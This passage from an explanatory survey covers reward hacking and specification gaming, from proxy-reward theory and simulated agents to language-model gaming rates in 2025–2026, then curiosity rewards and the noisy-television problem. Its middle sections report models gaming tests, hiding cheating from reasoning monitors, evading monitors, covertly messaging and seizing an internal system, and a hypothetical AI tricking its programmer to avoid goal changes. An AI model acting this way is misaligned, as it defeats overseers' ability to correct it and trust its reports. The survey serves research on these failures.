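The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. Any change that raises this proxy adds at least 1 to the true reward from those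 two rooms, and the kitchen, the only room the proxy leaves out, can lower it by at most 1, so the true reward cannot fall.

This safety depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. If it can also act at random, the pair of rewards becomes hackable. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, for a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Another cleans the attic one time in ten and otherwise does nothing, for an expected true reward and proxy reward of 0.1 each. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.1 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.1.

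Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. A proxy that ranks policies in the same order as the true reward is as good as the true reward, while a proxy that gives every policy the same value gives the agent nothing to learn from.

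The kitchen example contains the main idea of the proof. If two rewards rank policies differently but never in opposite orders, then one of them must tie two policies that the other separates, as the proxy ties "clean the kitchen" with "do nothing". Expected return is an average, so mixing a small chance of some third policy into one of the tied policies breaks the tie while hardly changing the expected return under the other reward. One can always choose the mixture so that the two rewards then rank the pair in opposite orders.

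The theorem also covers the set of policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy and the set of policies that are nearly free of randomness, so considering only one of these sets does not help. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does help. For any true reward and any such list with at least two policies that behave differently, some useful unhackable proxy exists that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. The designer still has to find it, and a small change in the true reward can make a proxy hackable. If the three rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

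The theorem's definition of hackability treats a loss of a thousandth of a point in true reward the same as a catastrophic loss. The definition is also symmetrical, so it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true one, which training is unlikely to reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem does show that no imperfect proxy can be certified as safe whatever the agent learns to do.

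*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition that better fits the contrast between weak and strong agents. It uses a reference policy to represent ordinary behaviour, and counts a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over that behaviour. In the formal version, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For the mail robot, a natural reference policy is walking the round, which delivers 6 letters, while the policy that maximises points delivers none.

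One response to errors that appear only under strong optimisation is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that do this, including Jessica Taylor's quantiliser (2016), an agent that picks at random from, say, the top tenth of the plans an ordinary agent might try. This makes any single plan at most ten times as likely as it is for the ordinary agent. If an ordinary mail robot would tip its tray once in 10,000 rounds, the quantiliser would do so at most once in 1,000. However, it also passes over most of the best plans that do the task as intended.

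### Sudden failures in simulated tasks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on how an agent's capability affects its exploitation of a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each proxy, and measured the true reward separately.

| Task | True reward | Proxies that led to a drop in true reward | Proxies that did not |
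|---|---|---|---|
| Driving cars in highway traffic | Short commutes and little acceleration | Too small a penalty for lane changes; average speed in place of commute time; speed measured only near a merge | Too small a penalty for acceleration |
| Setting restrictions in an epidemic | Health, economic and political costs | Political cost left out | Too small a weight on health |
| Dosing insulin | Expected cost of treatment | Health risk in place of cost | None |
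| Playing the Atari game *Riverraid* | Game score, or survival with smooth flying | None | Too small a weight on smooth flying; a penalty for shooting |

Pan and colleagues varied the agent's capability mainly by changing the size of its neural network. Depending on the task, the largest network was between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest. As networks grew, the proxy reward generally rose, but in five of the nine cases the true reward fell. In four of those five (all except the insulin task), it fell abruptly at a certain network size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. The team calls these switches phase transitions.

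The clearest case is a highway with an entry ramp, where the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars and the true reward depended on average commute time. Agents with small networks let their car merge, which slowed the others a little, while agents with larger networks parked it on the ramp.

An example with invented numbers shows why this earns a higher reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 slow to 20 metres per second, so the average speed is 20. If it stays put, the others keep driving at 25 and the average is 23.8, including the stationary car. Over a one-kilometre stretch, merging gives every car a trip of 50 seconds. If the waiting car is instead stuck for an hour, the other trips take 40 seconds each, but the average rises to about 210. The stopped car adds only a single zero to the average speed however long it waits, while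 every extra second of waiting increases the average commute time.

Three further experiments varied capability in other ways. In the traffic task, rounding the agent's actions less coarsely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic task, testing more of the population gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly. In *Riverraid*, the proxy with too little weight on smooth flying had seemed harmless as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward first rose along with the proxy and then declined.

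A bad proxy can still correlate with the true reward, so checking the correlation may not catch it. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation over 30 runs of each agent and found it positive in most cases, including cases where the true reward later fell. It was somewhat lower late in training than at the beginning. They also tested detectors that compare a new agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. A detector that guesses at random rates a bad agent as more suspect than a good one half the time. The three detectors they report did so between 45% and 89% of the time, and each fell below 60% on at least one task.

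The researchers designed all nine rewards to be flawed, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice. Their choice of true reward is also open to dispute. In the insulin task, agents with larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the researchers counted this as a failure because the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. A patient with good insurance might well prefer the lower risk. The traffic result does not depend on such a choice, because hardly anyone would want a car to stay on the ramp indefinitely.

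### Language models in 2025

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, often on tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for working code. Models with a lot of this training are called reasoning models, and they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

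Learned rewards can go wrong in harmless ways too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how OpenAI trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. ChatGPT began to mention them constantly. OpenAI then trained later models on some of ChatGPT's answers, and those models did the same.

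In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that recent models, mainly OpenAI's reasoning model o3, were gaming its software tasks. Rogero reproduces the report's comparison of different prompts for one task. The model gamed the task in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to "reward hack", and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Every figure is a multiple of five, which is consistent with about 20 runs for each prompt, so the differences between prompts may be chance. The high rate under all of them is less likely to be.

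Earlier in 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research had asked language models to beat a chess program, and some reasoning models interfered with the game instead of trying to win on the board. An independent replication, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, adapted this experiment along with one of METR's tasks and two others. Of the five models tested, o3 gamed the tasks by far the most, often against explicit instructions, and o1-preview, another OpenAI reasoning model, came second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged every run and was also one of the five models, which weakens the ranking. Chess against a much stronger opponent also leaves a model no honest way to succeed, so such tests show what models do when stuck but provide little evidence about everyday work.

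In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, then tested its behaviour on other tasks. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research, none of which the coding tasks required. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from ordinary chats but not from more complex tasks.

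The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was allowed. It still cheated, but the bad behaviour spread much less to other situations. One reading is that a model learns to disregard instructions only when its cheating breaks them. The method does not fix the faulty tests, and later work has found gaps in it. Researchers also do not understand well why it works.

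### What reasoning training changes

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight test settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one article's file is empty and a simple program checks only the format of the answers. The model games the task if it invents a summary without mentioning that the file was empty. In another, a model acts as an email assistant and decides which messages its user should read. The researchers measured how much more often it hid a message that recommended replacing it than one that recommended replacing a different assistant. Two settings use programming problems with one deliberately wrong test, so only a wrong program can pass every test.

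Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, though in one pair the first model had already learned from examples of reasoning. The second model gamed more in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 43% in settings without coding and by 301% in settings with coding, which makes sense because much of the training consisted of coding problems.

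Part of the increase reflects greater competence, because some of the models without reasoning training could not get far enough in the harder settings to game them. Likewise, a mail robot too clumsy to reach the stairwell cannot tip its tray there.

These results also differ from those of Pan and colleagues, whose agents trained on the reward they exploited. The language models encountered the eight settings only after training and received no reward for gaming them. Their training may have rewarded similar exploits, in which case the original fault is outer misalignment. Or they may have learned from honest successes to pursue high scores in general, which would be goal misgeneralisation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no access to the leading models' training tasks.

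More reasoning at test time had a weaker effect than more training. All six models tested gamed more at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning, so gaming does not simply increase with longer reasoning.

Telling models to skip any task they could not solve reduced the rate of invented summaries to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. Forbidding a particular exploit brought gaming close to zero in a setting about sales quotas, but made much less difference in the programming problems. Outside a laboratory, nobody knows every exploit in advance, so such instructions probably help less.

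### Rates in 2026

Figures for later models have been both higher and lower. Rogero cites a METR report on early 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of one set of tasks in about 80% of its attempts. In June the coding company Cursor used an AI auditor to check 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a test of software repairs. The auditor judged that the model had looked up a known solution instead of working it out in 63% of the successful attempts. The same month, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's standard software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested that way. The cheating was so frequent that METR did not treat the results as a reliable measure of the model's ability.

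Results differ across studies on whether capability makes gaming more common. Cursor found that more capable models gamed more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of impossible coding tasks, found the same except among Claude models, while SpecBench, which uses long coding projects, found that more capable models gamed less. These findings can be compatible because a more capable model can find more exploits but needs them less often, since it can do more tasks honestly. Kunvar Thaman's 2026 benchmark fits this explanation, since models that did not game standard tasks sometimes gamed harder versions.

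Rates have fallen on some tests that stay the same from one model to the next. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the developer's own safety tests, includes two sets of tasks that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, gives these rates of gaming:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding, no special instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
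| Impossible coding, told not to game the task | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer use, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible computer use, told not to game the task | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model gamed less throughout. It also responded to the instruction on computer tasks, where the older model had gamed more after receiving it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the new model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

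OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In it, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags cover more than specification gaming, so they do not give a rate for it alone.

A falling rate is good evidence only if models behave the same when they do not suspect a test. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* adds that in one test Sol nearly always reasoned about how the test would grade or monitor it. If a newer model no longer writes such thoughts down, observers cannot easily tell whether it still has them.

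### Repairing the reward and training again

Designers usually fix a bad reward by watching the agent, editing the reward and training again. Krcah did this with the jumping creatures, and Popov's team did it with the Lego bricks. This method works because neither a simulated creature nor a robot arm does anything to prevent the designer from changing the reward.

Byrnes argues that an agent capable of planning might resist changes to its goals. In his example, an AI that wants to cure cancer sees its programmer open a laptop. It predicts that letting the programmer change its goals would make a cure less likely, so it rejects that plan and looks for one that tricks the programmer into leaving it alone. The AI doesn't need a separate wish to survive, because staying as it is helps with almost any goal, a pattern that researchers call instrumental convergence.

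The same reasoning applies to a mail robot that can plan over 100 rounds and predict that its designer will watch the first five. If it tips the tray in the first round, it gets 20 points, the designer corrects the reward, and the robot delivers 6 letters in each of the other 99 rounds. Under the original reward, this plan earns 614 points. If the robot instead delivers letters properly for five rounds, the designer sees nothing wrong, and the robot can then tip the tray in every remaining round for a total of 1,930 points.

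The argument holds only if the robot values points in later rounds, including rounds after a correction. A robot that values only the current round gains nothing by waiting, so it tips the tray in front of the designer. Byrnes likewise attributes the danger to preferences about the future, especially the distant future, combined with flexible planning. The catalogue of simple agents cannot show whether training produces such preferences.

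Fixing a reward can go wrong even when the model makes no long-range plans. Ngo and colleagues note that a penalty for misbehaviour applies only to what supervisors catch, so it can teach a model which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found an example in 2025. Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps to detect cheating, but Rogero reports that when developers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

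A more serious case followed in 2026. According to Rogero, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months, at first to pass messages to each other and later to gain control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July, then removed the models' access, fixed the faults and continued the training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked outside computers, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Rogero does not show that the models had foreseen the repair, which changed their environment rather than their reward, but the behaviour continued after the known faults were fixed.

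Everyday experience with language models makes many people more hopeful. They think specification gaming happens only in agents too simple to grasp an instruction, and that better understanding will fix it. For example, a coding assistant asked to make sure that a file has no memory leaks will normally look for the leaks. It could satisfy the literal request by deleting everything in the file, but it seems to understand what the person means.

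The first of Byrnes's two replies is that understanding an aim differs from adopting it. In a thought experiment Byrnes borrows from the writer Scott Alexander, aliens prove that they created humanity and meant us to eat our children. We would understand their intention perfectly and still refuse to let them correct us. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research also suggests that understanding and adopting differ. They taught o3 what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then made the two conflict. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and this preference grew as training went on.

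Byrnes's second reply is that language models get their common sense, like most of their abilities, from imitating human text. People do not respond to a request about memory leaks by deleting the file. An agent that learned mainly from reward would not have this habit. Byrnes expects future brain-like systems to learn mainly from reward, so the good behaviour of chatbots is weak evidence of how those systems will behave.

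In all four pairs of models in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study, adding reinforcement learning made the model game more, which offers some support for this. But the 2026 system cards report lower rates of gaming, which one would not expect if reward training always wore away habits learned from imitation. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in how it graded the model during reinforcement learning, which is an example of repair and retraining. This approach depends on developers seeing what goes wrong, and the same system cards are less encouraging about that. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to try, and Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

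## Curiosity as prediction error, and the noisy-television problem

A curiosity reward does not describe a task, so it cannot describe one wrongly. But it is meant to measure what is new to the agent, a loose idea that its formula can fail to capture. Designers usually multiply the curiosity reward by a weight β and add it to the task reward, so the agent earns *r*_task + β*r*_curiosity at each step. Without a task reward, the agent learns from the curiosity reward alone.

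### The main formulas

In this table, *s* is what the agent observes now, *a* is its action and *s*′ is what it observes next. The expression ‖*x* − *y*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers, such as the pixels of two images.

| Reward | Formula | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 1/√*n*(*s*) | States the agent has rarely visited |
| Forward-model error | ‖*f*(*s*, *a*) − *s*′‖² | Outcomes that a learned model *f* predicts badly |
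| Learning progress | *e*_before − *e*_after | Outcomes that the model is getting better at predicting |
| Information gain | KL(*p*(θ given *D*) ‖ *p*(θ)) | Data *D* that rule out many possible models θ |
| Random network distillation (RND) | ‖*g*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*′)‖² | Observations unlike those the agent has seen |

Let *n*(*s*) be the number of times the agent has been in a state. With a bonus of 1/√*n*, the mail robot would earn 1 on its first visit to a square, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth. Some researchers use 1/*n*, which falls faster. Counting works poorly for a robot with a camera, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes one alternative, the pseudo-count, which uses a statistical model of past images so that visits to similar images count partly towards a new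 image's total.

A forward model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. Schmidhuber (2010) lists a system from 1990 whose reward was proportional to such a model's errors. This reward is attractive because it fades as the model learns, so the agent moves on to observations the model can't yet predict.

Information gain measures how far new data shift the probabilities that an agent assigns to different models of the world. Suppose the agent considers it equally likely that pressing a certain key always opens the office door and that it never does. Pressing the key once shows which is true, for a gain of one bit. Tossing a coin already known to be fair has an equally uncertain outcome, but the gain is zero because the result doesn't favour any model over another.

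In RND, *h* is a neural network with fixed random weights, and *g* is a second network trained to copy the outputs of *h*. The copy is poor on unfamiliar observations and improves as *g* trains on them.

### One update of a forward-model agent

Predicting every pixel of the next image is difficult and mostly pointless. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore built an agent that predicts a short list of features instead. One update goes like this:

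1. The agent observes *s*, takes action *a* and observes *s*′.
2. An encoder network turns the two observations into lists of features, φ(*s*) and φ(*s*′).
3. An inverse model guesses from the two lists which action the agent took. Training on this guess pushes the encoder to keep whatever helps to identify the action, and gives it no incentive to keep anything else.
4. A forward model predicts φ(*s*′) from φ(*s*) and *a*. The curiosity reward is η/2 times the squared distance between the prediction and the real φ(*s*′), where η is a scaling factor.
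5. The training algorithm corrects the forward model, and makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely.

For example, a single feature might represent a light beside the keypad that always comes on when the mail robot presses a key, with the value 1 when the light is on. If the forward model starts by predicting 0.5 and moves a fifth of the way towards the true value at each update, then with η = 2 the first press earns a reward of 0.25 and the second 0.16. The tenth earns less than 0.005, and by then almost any other action earns more.

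### Why a random screen never stops paying

Now replace the light with a screen of 200 pixels, each of which is 0 or 1 at random, with a fresh draw at every look. If the model predicts a value *p* for a pixel, its expected squared error is

½*p*² + ½(1 − *p*)² = ¼ + (*p* − ½)².

Even the best prediction, ½, leaves an error of 0.25 per pixel, or 50 for the screen, and further training cannot reduce it.

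A poster, by contrast, has a fixed pattern of 200 black and white pixels. A model that starts by predicting ½ everywhere and learns at the same speed as before gets an error of 50 at the first look, 32 at the second and 20.5 at the third. However many times the robot looks at the poster, the errors add up to no more than about 139. The television gives a reward of at least 50 every time, so three looks at it earn more than the poster ever can. The robot could do as well elsewhere only by finding something equally unpredictable at every step, and a building has a limited number of posters. In the long run, the robot earns the most reward by staying in front of the screen, which is the noisy-television problem.

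Better learning does not solve this problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) defines the reward more generally as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. Squared error corresponds to the case where the model assumes bell-shaped noise of constant width. A perfect model of the random screen assigns each picture a probability of one in 2²⁰⁰, so every picture has a surprisal of 200 bits. In general, a perfect model's expected surprisal equals the entropy of the outcome, so the agent will seek out the outcomes with the highest entropy.

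Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, calculate how much time an idealised agent would spend in noisy states if it tried to make its observations as varied as possible and could divide its time freely. Its time in each state is proportional to 2 to the power of *h*, where *h* is the entropy, in bits, of what it observes there. A state that displays one coin toss gets twice as much time as a state that always looks the same, and a state that displays ten tosses gets 1,024 times as much.

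Schmidhuber recognised the problem early. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) warned that such an agent would focus on the inherently unpredictable parts of its environment. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, whose positions are unpredictable and do not affect the agent. The controls can also introduce randomness. OpenAI ran curious agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with "sticky actions", a recommended practice in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's last move instead of carrying out the new one. This stops agents from memorising a route, but it also makes the outcome of moving between rooms uncertain, so the agent keeps earning reward for it however often it does so.

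### Where prediction error comes from

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error:

- **Too little data.** The model has seen few similar examples. The mail robot has never been on this floor.
- **Randomness.** The outcome is a matter of chance, as with the television.
- **An inadequate model.** The model lacks necessary information or is too simple for the pattern. The keypad's response depends on the time of day, and the robot has no clock.
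- **Imperfect learning.** A good model exists within the network's range, but training fails to find it.

Only the first source indicates novelty. Researchers call the uncertainty behind it epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it, and call uncertainty due to randomness aleatoric. A forward-model error combines all four sources into a single number. An inadequate model can trap an agent as much as the television does, because a robot without a clock will keep pressing the keypad as long as it cannot predict the response.

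### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues did not observe the noisy-television problem in the games of their large-scale study, so they built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms to provoke it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. With this task reward alone, it did not find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity reward added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

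The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in long enough runs the agent sometimes still reached the goal consistently. This result is milder than in the thought experiment, where the agent stays stuck for good. One likely reason is that the goal also gave a reward, so an agent that left the television and happened to find the goal had an incentive to return to it. The experiment does not show what an agent driven only by curiosity would have done.

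It does show a gap in Pathak and colleagues' method, one of the two that the team tested. Pathak and colleagues expected their agent to earn no reward for unpredictable events, because training doesn't reward the encoder for representing things that the agent's actions don't influence. That argument works for leaves moving in a breeze but not for a television with a remote control. A change of picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training rewards the encoder for representing the picture.

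### Random network distillation

In RND, the network *g* receives the new observation and predicts what the fixed network *h* will output for it, rather than predicting what will happen next. The target is never random, because *h* always gives the same output for the same input. The two networks also have the same design, which ensures that *g* can match the target. OpenAI concluded that these choices make RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

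RND solves the problem of unpredictable transitions to familiar places. If a sticky control sends the agent to either of two rooms it knows well, RND gives almost no reward for either, while a reward based on a forward model's error would persist because the model can't predict which room comes next. But RND doesn't help with a screen that never shows the same picture twice. With 2²⁰⁰ possible pictures, every look is a new observation that *g* has not been trained on.

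In principle, *g* could learn to copy *h* perfectly on all inputs, including static, but then RND would give no reward for a new room either. RND detects novelty only because *g* generalises imperfectly. Burda and colleagues checked with images of handwritten digits that ordinary training leaves this imperfection in place. They trained *g* mostly on zeros plus a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on that digit fell as the number of examples rose. This imperfection also keeps the reward for static high. Fickinger and colleagues later found that RND performed poorly in environments with random elements.

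### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) have the forward model also estimate how much the outcome varies by chance, σ². The reward for each pixel is the squared error minus ησ², where η is again a weight. For the random screen, the estimate should settle at 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

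They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary forward model kept giving far more reward for the random pairs, while the new method eventually rewarded both kinds equally. In small grid mazes with four or six rooms and a television the agent could switch on, the agent using the new method explored a significant part of the maze and the ordinary curious agent did not.

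The weakness is in how the network learns σ². Its training objective divides the squared error by σ² and adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of σ². In the simplest version, this objective is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, whatever caused the error. If the noise estimate adapts faster than the prediction, a new room that the agent could easily learn will look like noise and bring no reward. If the estimate adapts more slowly, the agent keeps watching the television until the estimate catches up. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) saw this second pattern when they repeated the digit test. The method took about 400 training steps to stop rewarding the digits, and until then it rewarded the two kinds of pair differently.

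### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber himself addressed this problem in 1991 by rewarding the agent for improvements in its model instead of for errors. The system had a world model, a second network that learned how reliable the model's predictions were in each situation, a controller, and a network that estimated the long-run value of actions. After each step, the reward was the change in estimated reliability. A random screen should give no reward, because the model's reliability there stops changing. In a simulated world of 100 states, some with random reactions and some with fixed ones, the model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

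The improvement is hard to measure. Comparing the error on the latest observation before and after the model trains on it still rewards the agent for watching noise. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a random pixel, the pixel turns out to be 1, and the update moves the prediction to 0.6. The squared error on that pixel drops from 0.25 to 0.16, so the agent earns 0.09, or 18 for the whole screen. But the model is no better at predicting the next picture, because it has only moved towards one that will not come back. For a predictor this simple, the apparent progress is always 36% of the error, so the television remains as attractive as before.

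Measuring a model's real progress requires estimating its typical error, and for years researchers thought this took too much computation. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible method was known, and Burda and colleagues gave the computation required as a reason for trying RND. Information gain is also hard to compute because it requires probabilities over all the parameters of a large network.

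Hou and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. A second network learns to predict the error that the previous version of the forward model would make in a given situation. The reward is this predicted error minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. For the television, the two are equal on average, so the reward averages zero. They prove that, for a certain kind of independent noise, the reward is zero when the information gain is zero and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gain.

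One experiment compared several rewards on Mountain Car, a simulated car in a valley, by counting how many of 100 cells the agent visited. Each cell covered a range of positions and speeds. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. One of the rewards was based on how much the predictions of a set of forward models, called an ensemble, disagreed. On pure noise, the models all learn to make the same prediction, so the disagreement fades.

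| Reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Error in Pathak and colleagues' features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Plain prediction error performs very well without noise but collapses when noise is added, which is the noisy-television problem. Learning progress loses the least, but it scores lower when there is no noise. Its lead over the ensemble is uncertain. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the spread between the runs for learning progress was about 15 points, more than twice the lead. The method that subtracts the noise scored low even when there was none, possibly because it mistook learnable events for noise, but the experiment did not test this.

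### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the total improvement in a model's predictions over everything the agent has seen. Computing this at every step would mean retesting the model on its whole history. But improvements on the same observation form a chain in which the intermediate terms cancel. If the error on the poster goes from 50 to 32 to 20.5 and eventually to 0, the improvements of 18, 11.5 and so on add up to 50 − 0. If future rewards are not discounted, the total therefore equals a sum of simple rewards, one for each visit:

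error now − error of the fully trained model.

This difference is 50 − 0 for the poster's first showing and 50 − 50 for the television. Plain prediction error is the special case where the second term is set to zero, as if everything were learnable. The shortcut version of learning progress replaces the second term with the error after a single update. Curiosity-Critic trains a separate network, the critic, to estimate the second term. The critic is also trained on errors after single updates, but it averages them over many visits and similar places.

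The test used a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black and white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random one at every visit. The agent started at the boundary and took 35,000 steps. Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's average error on the learnable left half. They used Euclidean distance instead of its square, so a model that predicts ½ for every pixel scores √50, or about 7.07. The figures are averages of five runs.

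| Reward | Final error on the learnable half | Share of late steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Learning progress (the shortcut) | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

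The agent rewarded for prediction error ended with a model no better than an untrained one. The two versions of RND differ only in their input. The version given pixels failed almost completely, but the version given the row and column of the cell avoided the trap, because positions repeat even when the images don't. OpenAI's claim that RND is immune therefore depends on the input the designer chooses. The position version also had no preference for the learnable half, and did only slightly better than random moves.

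Random moves beat four of the seven rewards, partly because the layout had no walls and the agent started on the boundary, so even an aimless agent could easily reach the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-count result to the time that agent spent on noisy cells, but time in the learnable half is evidently not the only thing that affects error. The visit-count agent spent more of its late steps there than the random agent did, yet its error was more than twice as high. An agent with a simpler critic, which kept a separate average for each cell, also reached an error of 1.91 with only 32% of its late steps in the learnable half.

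Curiosity-Critic may not recover if its critic overestimates the noise in a cell, because the reward then drops to zero, the agent stays away, and the critic gets little new data from that cell. An underestimate is corrected, since the reward stays high and the agent keeps returning. In the grid experiment, the agent moved at random 30% of the time, so it still visited some cells it would otherwise have avoided. This limited the problem, but in a large building such visits would be rare. Bhaskara and Wang have not tested the method beyond the grid, and how best to estimate the second term remains an open question.

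### Paying an agent to avoid surprise

The opposite approach rewards an agent for observations that are probable under its model. *SMiRL* (2019) uses this reward to train agents in unstable environments, which become disordered unless the agent acts. For example, if a draught keeps blowing the mail robot's letters about, shutting the window makes the room more predictable. *SMiRL* also suggests adding this reward to a task reward when the disasters to avoid are surprising.

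The same formula rewards the robot with the logarithm of the observation's probability, and in a quiet building it fails in the opposite direction from curiosity. Each look at the random screen earns −200 bits, the worst available score. A blank wall that the model predicts with certainty earns 0, the best possible score, so the robot can face the wall forever. Researchers call this the dark-room problem. As *SMiRL* acknowledges, the result again depends on what the agent observes, because adding or removing a sensor changes what counts as surprising.

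Fickinger and colleagues combine the two rewards by having two policies take turns controlling one body. The first is rewarded for leaving the second in surprising situations, and the second for making its surroundings predictable again. The first policy gains little by leading the body to a television if the second can walk away from it. In the paper's illustration, the second policy learns to lock the door of a room full of randomly moving objects. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the contest leads to full exploration, but only under assumptions about how the quiet states are distributed.

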